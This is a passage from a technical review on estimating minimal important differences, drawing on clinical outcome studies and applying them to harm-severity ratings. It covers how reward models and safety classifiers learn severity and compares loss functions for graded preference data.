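The estimators also give different results on real data. *Minimal important change of the Western Ontario Osteoarthritis of the Shoulder (WOOS)* (Larsen, Thillemann and colleagues, 2025) applied all four to data from 104 patients who had received an artificial shoulder joint in Denmark or Finland. The WOOS index runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is a healthy shoulder. Three months after surgery, the patients rated how much their overall condition had changed.

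| Estimator | Important change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted predictive modelling | 13.3 | −6.2 to 23.3 |
| Group average | 18.6 | 11.8 to 25.4 |
| ROC cut-off | 26.7 | 21.4 to 43.0 |
| Unadjusted predictive modelling | 30.2 | 25.7 to 34.3 |

The correction lowered the estimate here because 71 percent of patients had made an important improvement. The correction was large because the anchor's reliability was only 0.4. With a reliability of 0.6, as in the harm example, the same formula would have given about 21 points. The adjusted estimate should be less biased than the unadjusted one, but its interval is wide enough to include a loss of six points.

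Part of the disagreement comes from how improvement was defined rather than from statistics. Larsen and colleagues calculated the group average from the 21 patients who felt "minimally improved". For the other three estimators, they counted those patients as not importantly improved and drew the line at "much improved". The group average therefore estimates a smaller improvement than the others do.

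In a study by Lundquist and colleagues, the choice of that line changed the result more than the correction did. They followed 131 people with knee arthritis, most of whom did exercise programmes, and counted only "much better" and "completely recovered" as important. Only 19 percent met this standard, so the correction raised the estimate, as it does in the harm example, from 8.8 to 11.3 points on a 0 to 100 pain scale. When they also counted "a little bit better", the adjusted estimate fell to 5.2.

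The ROC method did worst in their data. Many cut-offs misclassified about the same number of patients. For daily activities, the best cut-off was negative, so a slight deterioration would count as an important improvement.

The estimators can give different results even when "yes" and "no" are evenly split. In *Measurement properties of the USER-Participation Restriction subscale and PROMIS® Ability to Participate*, about half of 416 rehabilitation outpatients had improved. On a 0-to-100 scale of how well people could take part in daily life, the ROC cut-off was 5.5 points, the group average 12.4 and the predictive modelling estimate 15.0. A developer should therefore choose the estimator, and where to divide "yes" from "no" on the anchor, before seeing any results, since the choice could otherwise decide whether a one-grade gap counts as important.

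### Sensitivity to the mix of scores

Two teams whose judges have identical standards could still get different MIDs because their pairs have different gaps. Vach and Saxer (2024), in *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution*, argue that a method with this sensitivity is disqualified. They reason that a clinical threshold should help compare treatments, so it should not depend on how well the treatment worked in the study that produced it.

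A simulation study tested six methods. It kept the relationship between a patient's change in score and their answer to the anchor question the same, and varied only the average and spread of the changes. In one set of simulations, the changes had an SD of 2, and their average rose from 0 to 6 points. The ROC cut-off and the unadjusted predictive modelling estimate rose from less than 1 to more than 5. The adjusted estimate, which used the older correction without the anchor's reliability, rose from about 1 to about 4.5.

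Only one method produced the same result throughout, about 2.5 points. Vach and Saxer call this value MID50, the change at which half of the patients report an improvement. In a logistic regression, MID50 equals −C / B, which in the harm example is 1.37 / 1.2, or 1.14 grades. It depends only on the probability of a "yes" at each gap, and adding more large or small gaps does not change that probability. A developer who added prompts about weapons would get the same MID50, as long as the judges and raters treated a given gap the same way.

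A method can pass this test without being accurate. Vach and Saxer point out that always setting the MID to 10 would also pass, and they do not recommend MID50 until someone has tested how well it recovers a true threshold. One reason for caution is that MID50 uses observed gaps, which include rating error. If the raters became more careless, an observed gap would be a less reliable measure of the true difference, and the curve would flatten. With separate judges, MID50 would rise even though no judge's idea of an important difference had changed. The close match between 1.14 and the adjusted value of 1.12 is a coincidence of the invented numbers.

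Vach and Saxer also suggest reporting the whole curve, because the probability of a "yes" at a given multiple of the MID depends on how steep the curve is. At twice the MID50, that probability might be 70 or 90 percent. In the harm example it is 80 percent.

### Ratings with a single grade

Newer methods estimate the threshold on the scale of true scores. One of these, longitudinal confirmatory factor analysis, infers a patient's true state from how several measurements of it vary together. It is also the usual way to estimate the anchor reliability that the adjusted formula needs. The model requires at least three measurements of the true state before treatment and three after. A questionnaire with many questions easily provides these, but a single question falls one short, because it provides one measurement and the patient's rating of change counts as another.

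Harm ratings usually have this problem because a rater gives each response one grade. Terluin, Pua and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the minimal important change of single-item measures*, solve it by adding an auxiliary measure, which must correlate with the single item but need not measure exactly the same thing. They simulated 15,552 samples of 2,000 patients, each under a different combination of conditions, with a true threshold of 0.8 throughout. The factor analysis estimate averaged 0.803, with a typical error of 0.07. The adjusted predictive modelling estimates averaged between 0.785 and 0.796, with a typical error of about 0.16.

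They then studied 411 patients who had knee replacement surgery. The single item was pain during activities, scored from 0 to 100, and the auxiliary measure was a set of pain questions from another questionnaire. In the factor analysis, the threshold was 0.98 SDs of true pain before surgery. To convert this into points, they multiplied it by 18.5, the SD of the pain scores, and by the square root of 0.90, the scores' reliability. This gave 17 points, compared with 21 for adjusted predictive modelling. Using pain at rest as the auxiliary measure gave almost identical thresholds, although the estimated reliability of the pain score fell to 0.59.

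The figure of 17 points is probably larger than the smallest important change, because nearly all the patients felt at least "a little improved" and the researchers therefore set the threshold at "much improved". They also refitted the model to random resamples of the patients to obtain confidence intervals, and it failed to reach a solution in 36 percent of cases with the pain questions and 59 percent with pain at rest. Fewer than 2 percent of the models failed in the much larger simulated samples, so a developer with thousands of pairs might have less trouble.

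To apply the method to harm ratings, a developer would replace the states before and after treatment with responses A and B. Nobody seems to have tried this, so any choice of auxiliary measure is a guess. One candidate is a rating of how easily a reader could act on the response. Another is an automatic harm classifier's score, if its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors.

Ease of action would correlate with harm across many responses, but it would miss the warning that separates the two crash-diet answers. The 2026 simulations allowed for auxiliary measures that, like this one, cover only part of the subject. Terluin and colleagues caution against adding many of them, because the model would then mostly estimate what the auxiliary measures have in common. For example, if a model had one harm grade and five ratings of practical detail, the threshold might no longer reflect a difference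 in harm.

### Present state bias

Present state bias is patients' tendency to judge a change too much by how they feel now, because they remember their earlier state poorly. In their 2024 simulations, Terluin and colleagues described the change that a patient perceives as

perceived change = q × (state now − average earlier state) + (1 − q) × (state now − own earlier state).

The weight q is 0 for a patient with perfect memory and 1 for one who uses only the present state. Suppose a patient's wellbeing rises from 2 to 5, and the average patient started at 4. With q at 0.5, the patient perceives an improvement of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 points, although the true improvement is 3.

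The bias barely changed the average error of the adjusted estimate but made individual estimates much less precise. With a true threshold of about 3 points, the SD of the errors was 0.5 without bias, 0.7 when q averaged 0.4, and 2.2 when patients used only their present state. Terluin and colleagues therefore consider the adjusted method safe only below 40 percent bias. The factor analysis stayed precise throughout, as long as it could weight the earlier and later states differently. In the knee replacement study, the estimated bias was over 80 percent, which is probably why the adjusted estimate was 4 points higher.

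Present state bias does not always occur. *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings* found that patients' ratings of change depended about equally on their earlier and present scores, in opposite directions, as they should. But the two scores together explained only 10 to 15 percent of the variation in the ratings, so most of what influenced the ratings remained unknown.

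Forgetting should matter less for a judge with both responses at hand, but the order of reading could still have an effect, especially with long answers. Psychologists have studied a similar problem by asking people which of two stimuli, shown one after the other, lasted longer. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, describe a model in which people partly replace each stimulus with a reference level. *Duration discrimination* gives it as

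D = [w₁X₁ + (1 − w₁)R₁] − [w₂X₂ + (1 − w₂)R₂] + b,

where D is the perceived difference, X₁ and X₂ are the two stimuli, R₁ and R₂ are the reference levels, w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a constant bias. If w₂ is 1, w₁ is 1 − q, R₁ is the average earlier state and b is 0, this is the formula for present state bias with the sign reversed.

The effect on harm judgements could be large enough to change a verdict. Suppose the true harm of the diet answers is 2 with the warning and 3 without it, and the average response in the session is 1.5. Suppose the judge's impression of the first answer moves 40 percent of the way towards that average. If the answer with the warning comes first, it seems like a 1.8, and the perceived difference is 1.2. If the answer without the warning comes first, it seems like a 2.4, and the perceived difference is 0.4. With a threshold of 1.1, the judge would call the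 difference important in the first order and unimportant in the second.

Random order prevents this error from favouring one response over the other, but does not remove it. In this example, the perceived difference averages 0.8 grades when the true difference is 1, so judges would say "yes" too rarely and the estimated MID would be too high. Earlier pairs may also affect judgments. *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination* describes a model in which the memory of the first stimulus shifts towards the stimuli of recent trials. A judge who had just read a series of bomb-making instructions might then remember the first diet answer as more harmful than it was.

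These experiments concerned durations, and nobody has shown that reading two chatbot answers works the same way. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since some duration experiments found that people gave more weight to the first stimulus. A developer could check whether order matters by showing judges some pairs in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

Medical researchers can also check how a patient's rating of change correlates with the scores before and after surgery. According to *Clinical cut-offs for hip- and knee arthroplasty outcome*, it should correlate equally strongly with both, but often correlates more strongly with the later score. For harm ratings, a developer could compare how strongly the judge's verdict correlates with the grades of the response read first and the response read second. The same article suggests asking patients about their current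 state at each visit, so that they don't have to rely on memory. Judges could similarly assign a consequence level to each response separately, and the developer could use the difference between the levels as the anchor.

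## Whether reward models learn small severity differences

An important difference between two harm ratings affects an AI system only if the reward model trained on those ratings scores the two responses differently. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence on this. It describes two reward models for a chatbot that Meta released that year, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Raters chose the better of two responses and said how much better it was. For the safety data, they also recorded whether each response was safe or unsafe. The table shows how often the safety reward model agreed with the raters on pairs held back from training, where guessing would give 50 percent agreement.

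| Pairs in the safety test | Agreement with raters (%) |
|---|---|
| Chosen response "significantly better" | 94.3 |
| "Better" | 76.3 |
| "Slightly better" | 65.7 |
| "Negligibly better" or unsure | 55.3 |
| One response safe, the other unsafe | 94.3 |
| Both unsafe | 59.9 |
| Both safe | 56.9 |

The model was nearly always right about large differences but hardly better than chance about the smallest. Average agreement was only 64.5 percent. Close pairs were common, and their share grew as the chatbot improved.

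### The safe/unsafe line and differences of degree

The last three rows of the table suggest that the model learned to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, but learned little about degrees of harm within either category. The same pair of crash-diet answers would belong to the group with 94.3 percent agreement if raters called only the one without the warning unsafe, but to the group with 59.9 percent agreement if they called both unsafe.

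The contrast could also arise because pairs that cross the line probably differ more in harm, so the model may be responding to the size of the difference rather than to the line. To test this, a developer could take only pairs that raters marked "slightly better" and compare those that cross the line with those that don't.

Touvron and colleagues also left out every pair in which the rater had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because they believed that people would prefer the safer response. This removed some mistaken labels from the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, but they could not filter the other pairs this way. They added a term to the training loss to teach the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. This term explains little of the contrast, because agreement on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response was already 93.0 percent without it.

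The figure for two safe responses may have little to do with harm, since raters could have chosen between them for other reasons. Adding some helpfulness data to the training mix was especially useful for these pairs, which suggests that helpfulness was one of those reasons. The 59.9 percent for two unsafe responses is therefore the closest of these results to a test of severity.

The difference between harmful and harmless responses can also be hard to detect. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether nearly 20 automatic measures of harmfulness ranked harmful responses above harmless ones to the same prompt. The best scored 0.823 on a scale from 0 to 1. Language-model judges tended to overrate the harmfulness of responses that agreed to a harmful request but gave no useful content, even when instructed to treat them as harmless. Such responses resemble harmful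 ones in tone, whereas many of the safe responses in Meta's data may have been plain refusals.

The line between safe and unsafe also depends on the scorer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a comparison of harm tests, applied each test's scoring method to the prompts of the others. For one test's prompts, the unsafe rate was 97 percent with that test's own scorer and between 12 and 45 percent with four others. Scores on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 were mostly near the two ends, so a reward model trained on such scores would have few small differences to learn from.

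### Noisy labels or a weak model

Low agreement on pairs close in severity can mean that the model fails to distinguish the responses or that the labels are often wrong. In the running example, single ratings order two responses to the same prompt correctly 71 percent of the time when they differ by one grade and 95 percent when they differ by three. A reward model that always ranked the two responses correctly would agree with the labels at exactly these rates. Rating error alone would therefore make agreement fall as pairs get closer, as it does in Meta's data.

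Repeated ratings can separate the two causes. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong and that the model picks the truly better response with probability *a*. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters', then

agreement with labels = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

Two independent raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². A developer can measure how often raters agree and use that rate to solve for *e*, then *a*. The table does this with invented rates of agreement between raters, for a model that agrees with 65.7 percent of labels, the figure for "slightly better" pairs.

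| Agreement between two raters | Wrong labels | Highest possible agreement with labels | Model's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 34% | 66% | almost 100% |
| 68% | 20% | 80% | 76% |
| 82% | 10% | 90% | 70% |

Poor labels or a mediocre model could each produce the same result alone, and both probably contributed in Meta's case. Touvron and colleagues found that raters agreed more on distinct pairs than on close ones, which suggests that the labels for close pairs were noisier. But the accuracy of their reward models was still rising with more data and larger models, so the models had not yet learned all they could from the labels.

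Two newer studies used extra ratings in this way, although neither tested a reward model for harm. For *T-IMPACT* (2026), a benchmark on misleading combinations of images and text, three people graded the severity of 500 items. The rank correlation between one rater and the others was 0.43, so the labels were noisy. An automatic severity score reached only 0.12 even after calibration, which leaves a large shortfall that noise can't explain. Calibration reduced the score's average error from 0.33 to 0.26, but partly by moving its estimates towards the most common severity level. A developer who looked only at the average error could overestimate how well the score tracked severity.

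The other study, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), had an independent labeller relabel a classifier's test items. The two sets of labels agreed on 89 percent of the items the classifier got wrong and differed on only 11 percent. This check would miss labelling mistakes that both labellers made.

The calculation above also assumes that every pair has a right answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) question this for preferences in general. They studied two datasets in which at least three people compared or scored the same responses, and found conflicting preferences in 39 percent of pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. Most conflicts involved matters such as length, style or an ambiguous prompt, rather than errors. Some concerned safety, including whether a chatbot should refuse. Counting such conflicts as mistakes would give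 a misleading estimate of *e*.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the size of a reward gap shows how much raters agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a smaller gap should mean more disagreement. But small gaps identified the pairs raters disagreed on slightly worse than chance, with scores of 0.44 to 0.49 (chance is 0.5), even when the researchers trained on every rater's label and not just the majority's. Models that predicted both an average and a spread of opinions scored higher, at 0.58 to 0.65.

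These datasets mostly concern helpfulness, but the result matters for harm ratings too, because a large gap between two reward scores may not mean that raters agreed about the pair. Training on how strongly raters prefer one response over another may help, since *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that it made reward models less confident about subtle differences.

### Severity levels and cost scores in PKU-SafeRLHF

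*PKU-SafeRLHF* includes a test that does not depend on comparisons. The researchers trained a classifier to label each answer as safe or as causing minor, moderate or severe harm. The table gives the classifier's precision (of the answers given a label, the share that deserve it), recall (of the answers that deserve a label, the share that get it) and F1 score, which combines the two.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
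|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, at any level | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Minor harm | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Moderate harm | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Severe harm | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

As with Llama 2, the classifier was much better at telling safe from unsafe than at judging degree. It missed more than half of the answers with minor harm, but it also did worse on severe harm than on moderate harm, so mildness may not be the main reason. Rarity could also be a reason. The precision, recall and false positive rate for minor harm imply that only about 3 percent of the test answers were at that level, and precision tends to be low for rare labels. The scores also don't show whether the classifier mistook minor harm for no harm or for moderate harm, which would be different problems for a developer.

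The same project trained a cost model, which is a reward model for harm alone and gives higher scores to more harmful answers. In addition to comparing pairs, its training includes a loss for each answer of

−log σ(*s* × cost), where *s* is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one.

This loss pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Adding a constant to every score would change the loss, so zero is meaningful here, unlike in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

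To check the scores, the researchers asked people to grade the safety of answers on a short scale where lower grades were less safe and 3 or below counted as unsafe. The cost scores followed the grades, and a score of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, at the boundary between unsafe and safe. This is good evidence that the cost model learned that boundary. It is weaker evidence that the model learned one-grade differences, because average scores can follow the grades closely even if many individual answers one grade apart are scored in the wrong order.

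*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises cost models of this kind because the comparison forces them to give one answer a higher cost even when both are harmless. The extra loss term should keep both scores below zero, but the gap between them may reflect the forced choice rather than any difference in harm. The paper also gives examples of scores that differ greatly from expert judgement because the cost model penalises certain words regardless of context.

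### Tests of severity ordering since 2025

The most direct test of severity comes from *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which defines four levels of harm for each of 11 topics. For privacy, the levels run from general discussion to instructions that someone could act on immediately. People assigned levels to 988 responses, with reasonable agreement on a sample (an alpha of 0.67). The table shows, for several safety classifiers, the percentage of responses labelled unsafe at each level.

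| Level | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | GPT-4o | BingoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 68.5 | 75.2 |
| 3 | 77.3 | 86.0 | 93.4 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 93.3 | 96.7 |

The first two steps change the verdict a lot and the last changes it hardly at all, as one would expect from classifiers trained to separate safe from unsafe responses somewhere around level 2. Low detection at level 1 is not necessarily a fault, since other developers' policies may count such responses as safe.

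Yin and colleagues found that a classifier's probability that a response is unsafe is a poor measure of the response's severity. For Llama Guard 3 and their own model, BingoGuard, the average probability for unsafe responses was above 0.9 at every severity level. They also looked at 279 prompts that each had several responses of different severity. The order of the probabilities did not match the order of the levels for 56 prompts with Llama Guard 3, 70 with MD-Judge and 80 (29 percent) with BingoGuard, even though BingoGuard was trained with severity levels.

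BingoGuard did much better when asked to predict the severity level directly, with an average F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o given five examples. It had therefore learned a good deal about severity that its probability of "unsafe" did not reflect. Part of its lead over GPT-4o may come from the training data, because a different text generator wrote the responses for each level and the classifier could have learned the generators' styles.

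A scale can also be well ordered without measuring severity. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) sorts responses into five levels by how much several safety classifiers agree that they are unsafe. The share of responses that are actually unsafe rises from 7 percent at the lowest level to 97 percent at the highest, partly because the researchers used these shares to arrange the middle levels. Because the levels are based on agreement, a mild insult that every classifier recognises as unsafe would rank above a dangerous chemistry answer that they disagree on.

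### The Configurable Reward Model

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a reward model on ordered severity data. The model takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. To train it on severity, they made pairs with the same response but one policy stricter than the other. For example, a crash-diet answer should get a lower safety score under a rule against all advice on rapid weight loss than under a rule against only life-threatening diets.

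They built the pairs in four steps:

- A language model divided each category of harm, such as violence, into narrower types.
- It ranked these by repeatedly picking the most severe type left.
- It wrote guidelines that banned the most severe type, the two most severe, and so on.
- The researchers tested each pair of guidelines on real conversations and kept it only if the stricter one reliably flagged whatever the more lenient one flagged.

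In the last step, a pair passed only if the lower limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval exceeded 0.95. Even a pair with no exceptions needed at least 59 flagged conversations to pass. The test was necessary because the rewritten guidelines often did not work as intended. When two researchers inspected 100 of the pairs that passed, 85 had the intended order.

The table shows how often several models put pairs in the right order. The first two result columns use guideline pairs made by this procedure from two collections of conversations. The last column uses pairs of different responses from the Safe RLHF dataset, where raters had preferred one response in each pair for being safer.

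| Model | Guidelines, BeaverTails (%) | Guidelines, WildGuardMix (%) | Responses, Safe RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.1 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 64.0 | 58.0 | 59.0 |
| New model, neither type of added data | 58.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| New model, severity data only | 76.2 | 65.7 | 76.6 |
| New model, severity data and added or removed categories | 78.2 | 64.8 | 76.3 |

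Adding severity data raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points, and also varying the policy's categories changed it by at most 2 points. These results support Jiang and colleagues' view that the improvement in ordering came mainly from the severity data. They also credit the severity data with most of the improvement in calibration, but the evidence for this is less clear. On BeaverTails, the calibration error fell from 0.056 to 0.049 with severity data, then to 0.017 when they added the category changes.

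A larger reward gap did not mean better ordering. On the Safe RLHF pairs, the version without the added data had a larger average gap (1.81, compared with 1.60 for the version with severity data), but its accuracy was more than 10 points lower.

The comparison with other models favors the new one, because none of the others had been trained to order pairs and the new model's training data included Safe RLHF. Jiang and colleagues also caution that they made the guideline tests the same way as the training data, so the results do not show that the skill carries over to other kinds of pairs. A model could do well on these tests by identifying which guideline is stricter, without using the response.

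The Safe RLHF column avoids that problem because the responses differ, but it mixes pairs that cross the safe/unsafe line with pairs that don't, so an accuracy of 76 percent could obscure the same contrast as in Llama 2. A better test would keep the policy fixed and have the model rank several unsafe responses to one prompt. The 279 prompts from Yin and colleagues would make this possible.

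## Turning a meaningful difference into a reward margin

The plain loss uses only the order of two responses, but developers with graded data can change it to also use the size of the difference. The main options produce quite different reward gaps for two responses one step apart, such as the crash-diet answers.

### Four losses for graded differences

In these formulas, g is the reward of the chosen response, here the less harmful one, minus the reward of the rejected one. The plain loss is −log σ(g).

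| Loss | Formula for one pair | What the developer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(g − m) | A margin m for each size of difference |
| Scaled | −w log σ(g) | A weight w for each size of difference |
| Soft label | −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g) | A probability p that the chosen response is better |
| Ordinal regression | −log [σ(t₂ − g) − σ(t₁ − g)] for a one-step difference | Nothing for each size, because the model learns the thresholds t₁ and t₂ |

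Meta used the margin loss for Llama 2, with larger margins for pairs that raters judged more different. With a margin of 1, training keeps pushing apart two rewards that already differ by 1, because their loss is the same as the plain loss for two equal rewards.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scaled loss, which gives pairs rated "slightly better", "better" and "much better" weights of 1, 2 and 3. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. This increases the pair's influence on training but does not set a target for the reward gap.

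A soft label replaces "this response is better" with the probability that it is better. Developers usually choose these probabilities by hand, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example for four levels of preference. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes putting the probabilities in the raters' guidelines, so that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of people would prefer the response. This wording suits a loss that learns from probabilities, but it doesn't capture how much less harmful one response is than another. Everyone might agree that a warning makes the diet answer slightly less harmful, and "slightly better" would then be the wrong label because it means that only 75 percent would prefer that answer.

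Liu and colleagues tested finer labels with simulated raters. They used a strong reward model to calculate a preference probability for each pair of responses, then sampled labels whose average matched it. A small Llama model trained on two-level labels chose correctly 76.7 percent of the time on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better answer. Accuracy rose to 80.2 percent with three levels, 81.0 percent with five and 81.9 percent with the exact probabilities. The simulation guaranteed that labels were right on average, but real raters' labels may not be. If raters are all too lenient towards answers with warnings, finer labels won't correct that bias.

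Developers do not need to discard pairs with no detectable difference, because training on these ties can also help. When ties made up a quarter of a training set of fixed size, the Llama model's accuracy on similar data rose from 92.2 to 93.4 percent, although its RewardBench score hardly changed.

The next table shows the reward gap at which each loss is smallest for one-step pairs. The second column assumes every label ranks its pair correctly, and the third assumes 74 percent do, as for a one-grade gap in the running example. The ordinal thresholds of 0.5 and 2 are invented and held fixed.

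| Loss for a one-step pair | All labels right | 74 percent of labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No limit | 1.06 |
| Margin of 1 | No limit | 1.73 |
| Scaled, same weight for every label | No limit | 1.06 |
| Soft label of 0.74 | 1.06 | 0.48 |
| Ordinal regression | 1.25 | 0.68 |

A model that memorises its labels can keep widening the reward gap under the plain, margin and scaled losses, but the soft-label and ordinal losses rise again once the gap is too large for a one-step difference.

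The soft label gives only 0.48 in the last column because it counts the noise twice. Each label assigns a probability of 0.74 to its own direction, but that direction is wrong in 26 percent of pairs, so the average target for the correct direction is 0.62.

The scaled loss can also shift the gap if right and wrong labels have different average weights. If the average weight is 1.5 for right labels and 1 for wrong ones, the gap rises from 1.06 to 1.47.

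### Reward units and grades

Rewards are in log-odds, so a margin of 1 means that about 73 percent of labels should favour the better response, not that the responses differ by one grade. The reward margin that a one-grade gap supports depends on how reliable the ratings are. With one rater per response, a one-grade gap has the right direction about 74 percent of the time, which supports a margin of 1.06. With five raters, the same one-grade gap has the right direction 97 percent of the time, which supports a margin of about 3.5.

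Reward ranges also vary between models. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. In the ordinal models of *Beyond Binary Preferences*, rewards stayed roughly between −4 and 2 during training. A margin of 1 would be about 3% of the first range and about 17% of the second.

A margin of one unit per grade also assumes that all steps between grades are equal and that the observed gap equals the true difference. In the running example, an observed gap of three grades corresponds to a true difference of only 1.65 grades on average.

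### Margins on noisy pairs

A developer can't apply a margin only to the correct labels, because nobody knows which ones they are. The margin pushes in whichever direction the label points. Let g now be the reward of the truly less harmful response minus that of the other, and let p be the probability that a label is right. The average loss is

−p log σ(g − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−g − m).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

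p × σ(m − g) = (1 − p) × σ(m + g).

The left side is how strongly the right labels widen the gap, and the right side is how strongly the wrong labels narrow it. Without a margin, the two sides are equal at g = log(p / (1 − p)). For the one-step pair, p is 0.743 before rounding, so the gap is 1.06. A margin of 1 increases the gap to 1.73.

The margin increases the pull of both right and wrong labels, but the increases don't cancel, because a single label's pull can't exceed 1 and wrong labels are already close to that limit. At a gap of 1.06, the margin raises the pull of a right label from 0.26 to 0.49, but that of a wrong label only from 0.74 to 0.89.

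| Share of labels that are right | Gap with no margin | Gap with a margin of 1 | Gap with a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 0.74 | 1.06 | 1.73 | 3.64 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |

A margin adds no reward gap when labels are evenly split, but it greatly exaggerates weak evidence. With a margin of 3, labels that are right 60 percent of the time produce a gap of 2.32, which corresponds to 91 percent agreement under the Bradley-Terry model. For the one-step pair, the evidence supports a gap of 1.06. A margin of 1 adds another 0.67, which comes entirely from the developer's choice of loss.

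Stretching the gap may still be reasonable if the developer has separate evidence that the difference is important. A one-grade gap between single ratings is weak evidence of this, because the true difference has only about a one in four chance of exceeding the MID.

### Llama 2 and HelpSteer2

Meta tested margins on Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, so the results don't directly concern harm. From the most distinct pairs to the closest, the smaller set of margins was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the larger set was 3, 2, 1 and 0. On the most distinct pairs, accuracy rose from 79.1 percent without margins to 80.4 with the smaller set and 80.7 with the larger one. On the closest pairs, the larger set lowered accuracy from 54.5 to 54.3 percent.

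The drop of 0.2 points is too small to prove that large margins worsen performance on close pairs. The clustering of reward scores into two groups under the larger margins is a clearer warning. When a model scores most responses as either good or bad, its scores barely distinguish the degrees of preference that graded ratings were collected to capture.

Wang and colleagues used a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to compare the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same data. They started from either the general chat model or a version they had first trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows RewardBench scores.

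| Loss | Chat model, overall | Chat model, safety | Ratings model, overall | Ratings model, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 | 94.3 |

The scaled loss had the best overall score from both starting points. Starting from the chat model, the margin loss scored highest on safety, 4.1 points above the plain loss, but that advantage nearly disappeared from the other starting point. The safety pairs mostly compare a refusal with compliance, and the training data contained no unsafe content, so the scores are weak evidence about degrees of harm.

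The comparison also provides little evidence about noisy labels, because the researchers had removed most of the noise. Three to five people compared most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. They dropped the 10 percent of tasks with the widest disagreement and the 22 percent whose average rounded to zero. These steps raised agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, from 0.49 to 0.88. A developer with one harm grade per response has far less reliable data.

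In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that reward models performed worse when trained on pairs made by subtracting separate ratings than when trained on direct comparisons. When raters compared two responses with the same helpfulness rating, they still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. In harm datasets that turn separate grades into pairs, two answers that both got a 2 for harm may likewise differ in a way raters would see if they read them together.

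### Ordinal regression with learned thresholds

*Beyond Binary Preferences* avoids choosing margins by hand. In its model, raters respond to the reward gap with some random error, and thresholds divide the possible gaps into zones, one for each label. Labels from −3 ("much worse") to 3 ("much better") give seven zones and six thresholds. If harm is graded from 0 to 4, the difference between two grades ranges from −4 to 4, which would give nine zones and eight thresholds.

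A reward gap between the two inner thresholds, which sit on either side of zero, means "about equal". If those thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5, the model would treat a gap of 0.3 as a tie. If the next threshold is 2, a gap between 0.5 and 2 means a one-step difference. The model gives a one-step label a probability of 0.36 when the gap is 1.25, the middle of that range, but only 0.09 when the gap is 4.

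Training adjusts the thresholds and the rewards together. Suppose every training pair already lies in its correct zone. Doubling all the rewards and thresholds keeps each pair in its zone but moves it further from the boundaries, so the loss falls. Doubling them again lowers the loss further, so there is no best solution. Noisy labels don't necessarily prevent this, because most pairs have only one label and a large model can memorise it.

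The researchers therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. It limits the thresholds directly and the rewards indirectly, since the rewards have to fit between the thresholds. In their experiments, the thresholds settled with the penalty but kept growing without it. Penalty weights between 0.1 and 5 worked best. Smaller weights made training unstable, and weights above 10 restricted the thresholds too much.

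The ordinal model made fewer and smaller mistakes than one trained with the plain loss. On RewardBench, it put 282 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 433 for the plain model. Its reward gap on those pairs averaged 0.501 and never exceeded about 2.5, while the plain model's averaged 3.827 and reached 20. Large mistakes can do more damage in training because a chatbot gains more reward by exploiting them.

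The fall in the average error from 3.827 to 0.501 is partly due to the smaller scale of the ordinal model's rewards, though. The penalty keeps all of that model's rewards small, which also limits the gaps it gets right, while nothing comparable limits the plain model. The models also had up to eight passes over the data, which gives the plain loss far more time to widen gaps than the usual single pass. Dividing each wrong gap by the model's typical correct gap would make the comparison fairer. The drop in the number of errors doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

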